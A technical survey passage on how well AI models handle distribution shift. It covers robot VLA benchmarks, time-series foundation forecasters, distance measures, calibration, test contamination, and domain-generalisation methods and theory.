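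| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard test) | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 88.6% |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 9.8% |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | 60.8% | 76.6% | 59.9% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 79.1% | 86.0% | 67.3% |
| Reworded instructions | 79.5% | 83.9% | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
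| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| All changes | 69.6% | 80.0% | 84.6% | 69.7% |

The first three models are almost equal on the standard test but up to 15 points apart on the altered tasks. The biggest improvement since 2025 is in coping with new starting poses. Part of π0.5's advantage may come from having seen similar changes during large-scale pretraining on robot data, which include many viewpoints and types of robot.

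The camera result for w²VLA shows that a model can handle one kind of new combination well and still fail badly on another kind of shift. w²VLA had learned how to move the arm towards an object at a given place in the image, but when the camera moves, the same place in the image corresponds to a different place in the room. It failed even though the researchers gave it the objects' exact locations in the image from the simulator. They suggest converting these locations into three-dimensional coordinates, which would not depend on the camera.

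The models made far less progress on LIBERO-PRO's hardest changes. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenes where objects had swapped places and on instructions that named a different object. OpenVLA and π0 still scored 0% on both, while π0.5 averaged 11%. The best version of the team's own model reached 27%.

π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus but 11% on these LIBERO-PRO tests, probably because here the robot has to reach for a different place or object, so it can't succeed by repeating a movement from training. Repeating a movement can work when only the lighting or background changes, because the correct movement stays the same.

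The team's method, APT, first uses images and actions, without any instructions, to train the part of the model that produces movements. It adds instructions once this part can control the arm. In a separate simulated test with varied layouts and instructions, the first stage raised success on unseen objects from 56% to 84%. The low scores on LIBERO-PRO show that a better order of training is far from a complete solution.

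### Current frontier language models

The failures of small models trained on letter strings don't carry over directly to the most capable language models, which learn from far more varied data. Many of these models also train by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions and receives rewards for good ones. Liang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't inspect most of the training data, so they rarely know whether a question combines parts in a way the model hasn't seen.

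*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how consistently these models answer simple questions, gives some indirect evidence. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

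Rare errors could explain most of a drop this size, even if every variant were equally familiar. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models are sensitive to small changes in a question. The test shows that occasional errors still matter for the best models, but not how well they handle new combinations. The results are much better than the near-total failures of the letter-string models.

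Models can also succeed at very long tasks despite occasional errors when something can check the steps. Kelly and colleagues list, among recent gains by language models, a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model using Lean can make many mistakes and still succeed, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

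Checking is harder when the model misperceives an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture won't correct the count by reasoning carefully from it.

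## Whether the size of a shift predicts the damage

Robot models often cope with a new background but fail when someone moves an object slightly, so the visible size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. People who monitor deployed models still tend to assume that a larger statistical distance between source and target data means a larger loss of accuracy. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance* and use the distance to estimate how well a model will do on data it has never seen. General bounds such as the one by Ben-David and colleagues don't show whether the assumption holds, since a model can do far better than its bound.

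Pretrained forecasting models are a convenient test case because their inputs are plain numbers, which makes distances easy to compute, and the correct answers arrive soon after each forecast. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these models now beat tuned task-specific models on public benchmarks without retraining.

### How a pretrained forecaster works

Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM take a window of a series' recent values, called the context, and predict the values that follow. *Chronos-2* describes these steps:

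1. The model calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the context and replaces each value $v$ with $\sinh^{-1}\big(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\big)$. The inverse hyperbolic sine leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses extreme ones.
2. It cuts the result into patches, which are short blocks of consecutive values, and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
3. A transformer combines information across the patches, and across related series if the user supplies any.
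4. The model outputs 21 quantiles for every future step. The 90% quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should fall below nine times out of ten.
5. It reverses the first step to return to the original units.

TimesFM also standardises its input and uses patches of 32 values. The original version, described in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023), could have longer output patches, for example 128 values. To forecast 256 steps, such a model predicts the first 128, adds them to the context as if they were real observations, and then predicts the rest. TimesFM-3, which *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares with classical methods, produces the whole forecast in one pass.

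### Measuring the distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average amount by which the values of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. If $F_\mu^{-1}$ and $F_\nu^{-1}$ are the quantile functions of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\,du.$$

For two samples of the same size, the distance is the average gap between matching values after both samples are sorted. Suppose one road has speeds of 30, 50 and 60 mph and another has 62, 40 and 54. After sorting, the second list is 40, 54 and 62, so the gaps are 10, 4 and 2 mph and the distance is about 5.3 mph.

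A distance computed on sorted readings ignores their order. The distance between the series 10, 20, 30 and 30, 20, 10 is zero, although one is rising and the other is falling, and a forecaster should predict different next values for them.

### Why a change of level can be harmless

A distance can also be large when nothing relevant to the model has changed. Let $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of a window $x$, and let $g$ be everything the model does to the standardised window, including the inverse hyperbolic sine and its reversal. If $z$ is the standardised window, the forecast is

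$$f(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,g(z), \qquad z=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x)>0.$$

Now multiply every value by some $a>0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$, so the standardised window is the same as before:

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\,m(x)+b)}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The network therefore returns the same output, and converting it back to the new units gives

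$$f(ax+b)=\big(a\,m(x)+b\big)+a\,s(x)\,g(z)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

This property is called affine equivariance. For example, the windows 10, 12, 14 and 110, 112, 114 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22 when normalized, so a model that forecasts 16 for the first must forecast 116 for the second. If the true next values are 15 and 115, the error is 1 in both cases, even though the windows are 100 apart. Adding 1,000 instead of 100 would make the distance ten times larger and leave the error at 1. Doubling the series to 20, 24, 28 doubles the error but keeps it the same percentage of the true value. Every quantile follows the same rule, so a prediction interval moves with the data and covers the outcome as often as before.

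Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether the released models' forecasts scale and shift with their input. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast. Adding 1,000 to the window changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM deviated by less than one part in a million.

The proof applies only when the change affects both the past and the future. If a series runs 10, 12, 14 and then jumps to 115, a forecast of 16 is wrong by 99. Standardisation can help only once the context contains the new level. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, found that pretrained forecasters of New Zealand's economic growth lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models, which is consistent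 with this.

Standardising can also discard useful information. *FIC-TSC* (2025), a paper on classifying time series, finds that standardising can make different classes look more alike and lowers performance on some datasets.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

In an audit of road-traffic forecasts, Bishi and colleagues tested whether distance predicts damage. They used speeds from 207 road sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and vehicle counts from 716 in San Diego. They gave frozen copies of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 the last 512 readings from each sensor and had them forecast the next 12. In each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a different location. For each comparison, the table shows the distance between the two sets of raw readings and the change in mean absolute error, the average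 size of the forecast errors.

| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
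| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset. Off-peak hours were the most distant shift in all three datasets, yet both models did better there. The largest increase in error was 29%, for Chronos-2 on San Diego weekends, which were the least distant shift in that dataset.

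The team divided each distance by the largest in its dataset, averaged the two models' changes in error, and compared how the nine shifts ranked on each measure. The rank correlation was −0.47, so larger distances tended to go with less damage, but about a fifth of random orderings would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction (p = 0.20). With only nine shifts, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The audit doesn't support the common assumption, but it can't rule out a modest positive relationship. Two other measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) and the difference in means, were no better at predicting damage, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.41.

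Differences in difficulty explain much of the negative trend. Off-peak traffic is easier to forecast by any method, and even a simple historical average had lower errors there. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's loss of skill relative to the historical average, the correlation became +0.02. The Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average lost even more accuracy on them. San Diego weekends still had the largest loss of skill.

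Whether a shift appears to do damage also depends on the error measure. Few vehicles pass San Diego's sensors off-peak, so a small error is a large percentage of the count. Chronos-2's percentage error there rose by 63% even though its error measured in vehicles fell by a third.

Affine equivariance can't fully explain why the distances failed. If changes of level and scale were the only problem, standardising every window before calculating the distance, as the models do, should have helped. But across the 18 individual results, the correlation was −0.56 after standardising and −0.51 before. The standardised distance still ignores the order of the readings, and the differences in difficulty remain.

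The audit covers one field and two models. It measures the distance between two parts of the data in use, not between the pretraining data and the target. One result depends on how the team grouped the sensors. With other groupings, error at San Diego's held-out sensors rises instead of falling.

### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

The San Diego failure happened mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays, while TimesFM's rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays. A likely reason is the length of the context. In San Diego, 512 readings cover five days and eight hours, so from 8 a.m. on a Saturday the context contains only weekdays and the start of that Saturday. On Sunday it includes all of Saturday. The models also received no dates. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the contexts in the other two datasets covered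 less than two days and the models did no worse on weekends there.

Bishi and colleagues tried several repairs. The errors in the table are for San Diego weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, frozen | 26.14 |
| TimesFM, frozen | 23.82 |
| Chronos-2 with a self-supervised adapter | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 with 48 hours of context | 26.80 |
| TimesFM with 48 hours of context | 23.11 |
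| Choosing a model by timestamp | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |

The adapter is a form of test-time adaptation. It adds a few adjustable weights to Chronos-2 and updates them on each new context, without using any future values. The team learned the initial values of these weights from weekday data. They predicted in advance that the adapter would remove at least a tenth of the damage. It reduced the weekday loss by 13.1% but made weekend forecasts worse at every horizon.

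Choosing the model by timestamp worked better. The team compared Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average on validation data, and picked the one with the lowest error for weekdays and for weekends. This led them to use Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, so the 21.57 is the historical average's error. The method requires labelled weekend data, and it replaces the failing model without making it more robust.

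Graph WaveNet, a network designed for traffic, did better when its training data included weekends. Its error was 15.35 after training on a small sample that included them, and 29.27 after training on an equally small sample of weekdays.

Some promising repairs remain untested. The audit tried only shorter contexts, but Chronos-2 can use up to 8,192 past values, which would cover about 85 days of the San Diego data, including a dozen earlier Saturdays. Chronos-2 also accepts facts about the future as inputs. In a retail example in *Chronos-2*, sales had stopped because a shop was closed. The model predicted the reopening when given the shop's opening days, but not from the sales figures alone. Supplying the day of the week might improve traffic forecasts in the same way.

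### When distance does predict error

Chen and colleagues trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 30 datasets in the study, which ranged from electricity use to Covid deaths. For models trained on traffic or electricity data, the correlation between error and the distance from training to test data was above 0.60. For some other training sets, including one of hourly Uber rides, the correlation was negative.

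Both findings can hold because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues cut each dataset into windows of 48 steps and described the windows by a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Their distance between two datasets is

$$d^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\Big).$$

The mean vector has a separate entry for each step, and the covariance matrix describes how the steps vary together, so this distance depends on the order of the readings. It distinguishes 10, 20, 30 from 30, 20, 10, unlike the distance in the traffic audit. Chen and colleagues also measured the distance from the model's own training data. An unfamiliar pattern can do more harm to a model trained on a single dataset than to one pretrained on many.

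Bishi and colleagues suggest another reason for the higher errors, namely that separate datasets differ more in level and scale. This is less convincing, since a model that standardises its windows should be unaffected by such differences, and Chen and colleagues had also rescaled every dataset to the range from 0 to 1.

The correlation above 0.60 may partly reflect near-duplicates. The 30 datasets include four versions of electricity data and two of traffic data, and each comparison includes the training dataset itself. These cases should have small distances and low errors, which would strengthen the correlation without showing that the distance can rank truly new datasets.

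Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, also link accuracy to how closely the test data resemble the pretraining data. The pretrained models they tested forecast simple artificial waves well but one household's daily electricity use poorly. However, the household series may be harder to predict, and errors on series with different scales are not directly comparable.

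### Accurate forecasts with overconfident intervals

A forecaster can also fail under shift by being too sure of itself. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that 80% prediction intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, measured the coverage error of such intervals:

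$$\big|\text{share of outcomes outside the interval}-0.20\big|.$$

One study tested six pretrained models on Poland's electricity load, a US stock index fund and second-by-second vehicle counts from a Romanian junction. On the vehicle counts, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead. For forecasts covering the next half hour, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only about 7% of the outcomes and Moirai's about 24%, which are coverage errors of 0.73 and 0.56. The errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex, a recurrent network, stayed below 0.06 at every horizon.

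The recording lasts only about two hours and allows just two test windows at the longest horizon, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the problem also appeared in the longer datasets. On the Polish data, Moirai's four-week forecasts had an average percentage error of 6.6%, close to Chronos-2's 6.4% and far below the 19% of a classical model. Yet the average amount by which outcomes fell outside its intervals was more than four times as large as in its 12-hour forecasts, a problem that checking accuracy alone would have missed.

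Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Beyond Accuracy*. The five pretrained forecasters they tested were better calibrated than the baselines and tended not to be systematically over- or underconfident. But averaging over forecast steps can hide errors. If 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes at early steps and 65% at later ones, their average coverage is still 80%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that an error measure pooled over all steps can never exceed the average of the errors at each step. It also finds that intervals can be too narrow for some predicted values and too wide for others, even when the average looks right.

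The same study tested correcting the probabilities using the earliest 20% of the forecast windows in each dataset, without retraining the models. Calibration at individual steps improved in 62% of model-dataset combinations, and it improved most where it had been worst. This correction needs past outcomes from the target, so it isn't available on the first day of use.

### Test series in the training data

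Contamination of training data with test data is a concern for image models and is widespread in forecasting. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained forecasters. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Some models were trained on an Australian electricity dataset that was used as a supposedly unseen test for others.

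Overlaps between training and test data are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and combine datasets. Das and colleagues list 862 hourly traffic series among TimesFM's training data, and Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues found what appears to be the same dataset in the benchmark used to test TimesFM. In documented cases, such leakage improved test scores by over 50%.

Leakage can also be indirect, and removing duplicate series would not prevent it. A model trained on German share prices from early 2020 has learned the shape of the Covid crash. It may forecast American share prices for the same weeks well, even if it was never trained on them, because the crash moved both markets.

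At least two of the three datasets in the traffic audit are in a public collection of pretraining data, and Bishi and colleagues couldn't check whether Chronos-2 or TimesFM had trained on them. But they compared weekdays with weekends from the same dataset, so memorisation could have helped the models on both. Memorisation is therefore a less serious problem for their comparison than for a ranking of models by accuracy.

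*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff. Looking for datasets the model wasn't trained on is less reliable, because many developers don't publish their training data and later models may be trained on the test data. Using the cutoff also prevents indirect leakage, since no training series can contain events from after it. But each new model has a later cutoff, so researchers must keep collecting test data.

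## Training for shifts that have not been seen

The distance between source and target data poorly predicts how much a shift will reduce performance, and developers often have no target data before deployment. They usually prepare for an unknown target with domain generalisation, which uses the differences between several source domains as examples of what can change. They can also modify a trained model by averaging it with another model or by drawing on general knowledge about the task.

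### Three training objectives

Suppose there are $m$ training domains, and let $R_e(f)$ be the risk of model $f$ on domain $e$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) states its objective as the average risk over the domains:

$$\min_f\;\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f).$$

ERM assumes that the target resembles this mixture of training domains.

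Worst-group training lowers the risk on whichever domain has the highest:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e}\;R_e(f).$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a common form of DRO, gives more weight during training to domains with larger errors. The target can be any mixture of the training domains. If domain $e$ makes up a share $\lambda_e$ of the target, and model $f$ has risk $R_e(f)$ on that domain, the target risk is $\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)$, which is never more than the largest $R_e(f)$. This guarantee doesn't cover a target that includes data from outside the training domains.

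Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into a part $\phi$ that computes features and a classifier $w$ that uses them. The same classifier has to be the best possible one for those features in every domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that if the relation between some features and the answer is the same in all the training domains, it will also hold in the target domain. In practice, developers replace the strict constraint with a penalty.

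### Shape and colour in two domains

Suppose the training data in the earlier shape and colour example come from two equally large domains, and colour is less reliable in one of them. The table shows how often each cue is right.

| Cue | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Colour, when it agrees with shape | 96% | 92% | 25% |
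| Colour, when it disagrees with shape | 75% | 57% | 4% |

ERM learns to classify by colour, which gives 85% accuracy on the pooled training data and 10% on the target domain. Worst-group training also learns to use colour, because colour is 80% accurate even in the training domain where it does worse, while shape is 75% accurate. It would switch to shape only if colour were less than 75% accurate in one of the training domains.

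IRM produces a classifier that uses shape, provided that the loss depends on the predicted probabilities. The best prediction from colour has 90% confidence in the first domain and 80% in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. Using colour together with shape violates the constraint for the same reason. The best prediction from shape has 75% confidence in both domains, so it satisfies the constraint. The resulting classifier is ten points less accurate in training than one that uses colour, but its accuracy stays at 75% at the target. With the 0-or-1 loss, the constraint would not exclude colour, because "follow the colour" is the best rule for colour in both domains.

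With only one training domain, the constraint just requires the best classifier for that domain, which is already the goal of ordinary training, so IRM also produces a classifier that relies on colour. Adding domains doesn't help if colour is equally reliable in all of them, since IRM can identify a relation as unstable only if it varies between them.

### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested such methods on DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets with several domains each. The domains of PACS, for example, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each domain in a dataset, the researchers trained on the other domains and tested on that one. The first release, in 2020, compared nine methods and trained 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy on the domain left out of training, under three ways of choosing each method's settings.

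| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a held-out training domain | Chosen on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Best of the nine | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under the same selection rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, a set of images of household objects, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. The researchers attribute these results to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. Augmentation works partly by removing features the model could otherwise rely on, as when a model trained on images of each object in random colours can't use colour to recognise it.

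Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, closely resembles the example of shape and colour. It contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. When the researchers chose settings using validation data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose settings using labels from the target domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a more stable rule, but choosing settings on the training domains favoured models that used colour.

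### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training is still hard to beat with invariance alone, but other methods now clearly outperform it. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on five DomainBed datasets. The averages in the table include a fifth dataset, VLCS.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
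| ERM | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| SRA | 86.3% | 66.4% | 49.5% | 44.5% | 64.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD with IRM | 88.1% | 70.4% | 49.6% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| SRA, SWAD and several models | 89.2% | 73.2% | 52.2% | 48.7% | 68.6% |

SWAD averages a network's weights from different points in training. It raised the average score by 3.6 points, and adding IRM reduced that gain by 1.5 points. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, a large collection that includes clip art, paintings and quick drawings. SRA, the team's own method, makes features similar across domains only among inputs with similar predicted answers. The best result also averages the predictions of several trained models, so SRA accounts for only part of the improvement.

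Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report results on four of these datasets but do not include IRM. ERM averaged 59.8% with ResNet-50, the network used in the 2020 study, and 61.9% with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Their method, MESSI, averaged 66.2% with DeiT-S. It adds six small expert networks and aligns features mainly between domains that use the same expert. Much of the gain comes from the added experts. On PACS, ERM scored 86.2% with plain DeiT-S and 89.1% with the experts, while the full MESSI method scored 90.9%. Training MESSI took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a ResNet-50.

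Gains over ERM also vary widely between tasks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. The table compares ERM with the best of eight specialised methods and with a model trained on the target data.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
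| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

These gains overstate what a developer could expect, because picking the best method for each task requires target labels. MBCD, the best method for kitchen actions, scored slightly below ERM on motor faults. The comparison did not include IRM. On most of these tasks, the methods' scores differ much less from each other than from the score of a model trained on the target data.

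### Test domains that are no longer new

Models trained on web images have probably seen many paintings, cartoons and sketches, so DomainBed scores may be a poor measure of how they handle a new domain. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate an unseen domain by making CLIP forget one. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could hardly distinguish its embeddings of DomainNet pictures from those of random noise, while further training CLIP on 595,000 captioned web images to preserve its general abilities.

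| Test images | Original CLIP | Further training only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Compared with further training alone, forgetting lowered accuracy by 14 points on clip art and about three on ImageNet, so most of the damage was specific to DomainNet. However, the procedure deliberately disrupts how CLIP represents these pictures, so it would probably lower accuracy on them even if CLIP had never seen them before. The drawings researchers found in LAION are better evidence of earlier exposure.

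Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Fine-tuning helped less, or did more harm, on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. The gain from fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.76 with a score that combined how unfamiliar the images and class names were, but only −0.10 with a score for the images alone. New classes may therefore explain more of this pattern than new visual styles.

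### When forcing invariance does harm

Vuong and colleagues explain the weak results of specialised methods by distinguishing what a model needs from what would guarantee its success. They assume that the input reveals some stable features that contain all its information about the answer, and that the training domains together cover every value of those features. Two conditions are then necessary for a model that is optimal on every domain:

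- The model is optimal on each training domain.
- Its internal features keep all the information about the stable features.

A model that is optimal on its training domains will also be robust to unseen shifts if any one of three conditions holds: its internal features contain only stable information, the training domains cover every combination of stable and unstable features, or the model is also optimal on altered copies of the data that include every change that leaves the stable features intact. A developer with only a few training domains can't check any of these conditions, so training methods can only push a model towards them.

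Enforcing too much invariance can remove information that a model needs to predict the label. Suppose 90% of patients are ill at one hospital and 10% at another, and a method forces the features to have the same distribution at both. Any classifier that uses these features will call the same share of patients ill at each hospital, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 80 percentage points, however clear the symptoms are. Augmentation carries a similar risk, because changing colours at random is harmless for many objects but can make the label of a traffic light wrong.

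Compressing the features can also remove useful information. Vuong and colleagues tested a penalty that discourages a network from keeping information about its input. When they made the penalty 100 times stronger, average accuracy on PACS fell from 88.1% to 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

More training domains can make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if features must be exactly invariant across all domains, adding a domain can never increase the information those features carry about the answer. In an experiment with rotated and coloured digits, they added training domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Accuracy with CORAL, a method that aligns the features of all domains, peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%. With a much stronger alignment penalty, it peaked at 67.7% and ended at 59.8%.

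*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes lowering the invariance penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. This makes sense when the stable features determine the answer, as an animal's shape does in a clear photograph. But it would rule out the right solution in the example of shape and colour, because colour adds information in both training domains and the classifier with the lowest training error therefore uses it. IRM succeeds there only because it allows a higher training error. The analysis by Vuong and colleagues doesn't cover this example, since no classifier is optimal on every domain. Whether a developer should give up source accuracy therefore depends on whether the stable features determine the answer, which may not be clear from the training data.

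### How many training domains are enough

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) treat the training domains as a random sample from a larger family. They assume that at least one available classifier has reasonably low error on every domain in the family, but they assume nothing about how the domains resemble each other. They aim to find a classifier whose error exceeds a threshold $\tau$ on at most a small share $\gamma$ of new domains.

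The number of training domains this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension. Let $\alpha$ be a margin below the threshold. A class of classifiers shatters a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, it contains a classifier $h_E$ with

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_E)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for } D\in E,\qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h_E)>\tau\ \text{ for } D\in S\setminus E.$$

The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

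For example, suppose two hospitals print a mark on the X-rays of patients from their lung wards, and each hospital uses a different mark. There are four classifiers:

| What the classifier uses | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The lungs | 10% | 10% |
| Hospital A's mark | 10% | 50% |
| Hospital B's mark | 50% | 10% |
| Nothing (it guesses) | 50% | 50% |

With $\tau=30\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, an error below 20% is good and one above 30% is bad. All four combinations of good and bad occur, so the dimension is 2. With 50 hospitals, 50 different marks and classifiers that can read any set of marks, the dimension would be 50, and a classifier could do well at 49 hospitals and fail at the last one. If all the hospitals used the same mark, a classifier that read it would do well at all of them. The dimension would be 1, because no classifier would be good at one hospital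 and bad at another.

Dwork and colleagues prove a guarantee for worst-group training on $n$ domains, given enough labelled examples from each. If the dimension is $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of new domains on which the classifier fails is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, although this lower bound uses a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. For a dimension of 10 and a failure rate of 5%, $d/\gamma$ is 200 domains, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. PACS provides only three training domains at a time, too few for the theory to give a useful guarantee.

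The dimension is at most about $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. So any class that can be learned from ordinary samples can also generalise to new domains, given enough training domains.

ERM doesn't have the same guarantee. Suppose one classifier has 30% error on every domain, and another has no errors on half of the domains and 50% error on the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it fails on half of all new domains. This may partly explain why worst-group training looks better in theory than in DomainBed, which reports average accuracy.

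Assuming that domains are sampled at random is unrealistic if all the data come from large research hospitals and the target is a rural clinic. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) instead lets an adversary choose both the source domains and the target. No fixed error rate is then achievable, because the sources could all be identical and provide no information about a very different target. The paper therefore compares the learner with the classifiers in a given class that have an error of at most $\beta$ on every source. The source data give no reason to prefer one of these to another, so the learner only has to do about as well on the target as the worst of them. This guarantee is useful only if the sources are informative enough that even the worst one does well.

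Suppose that the class has VC dimension $v$ and contains a classifier with an error of at most $\alpha<\beta$ on all $k$ sources. In the worst case, the number of labelled source examples the learner needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;k\,\big(v+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

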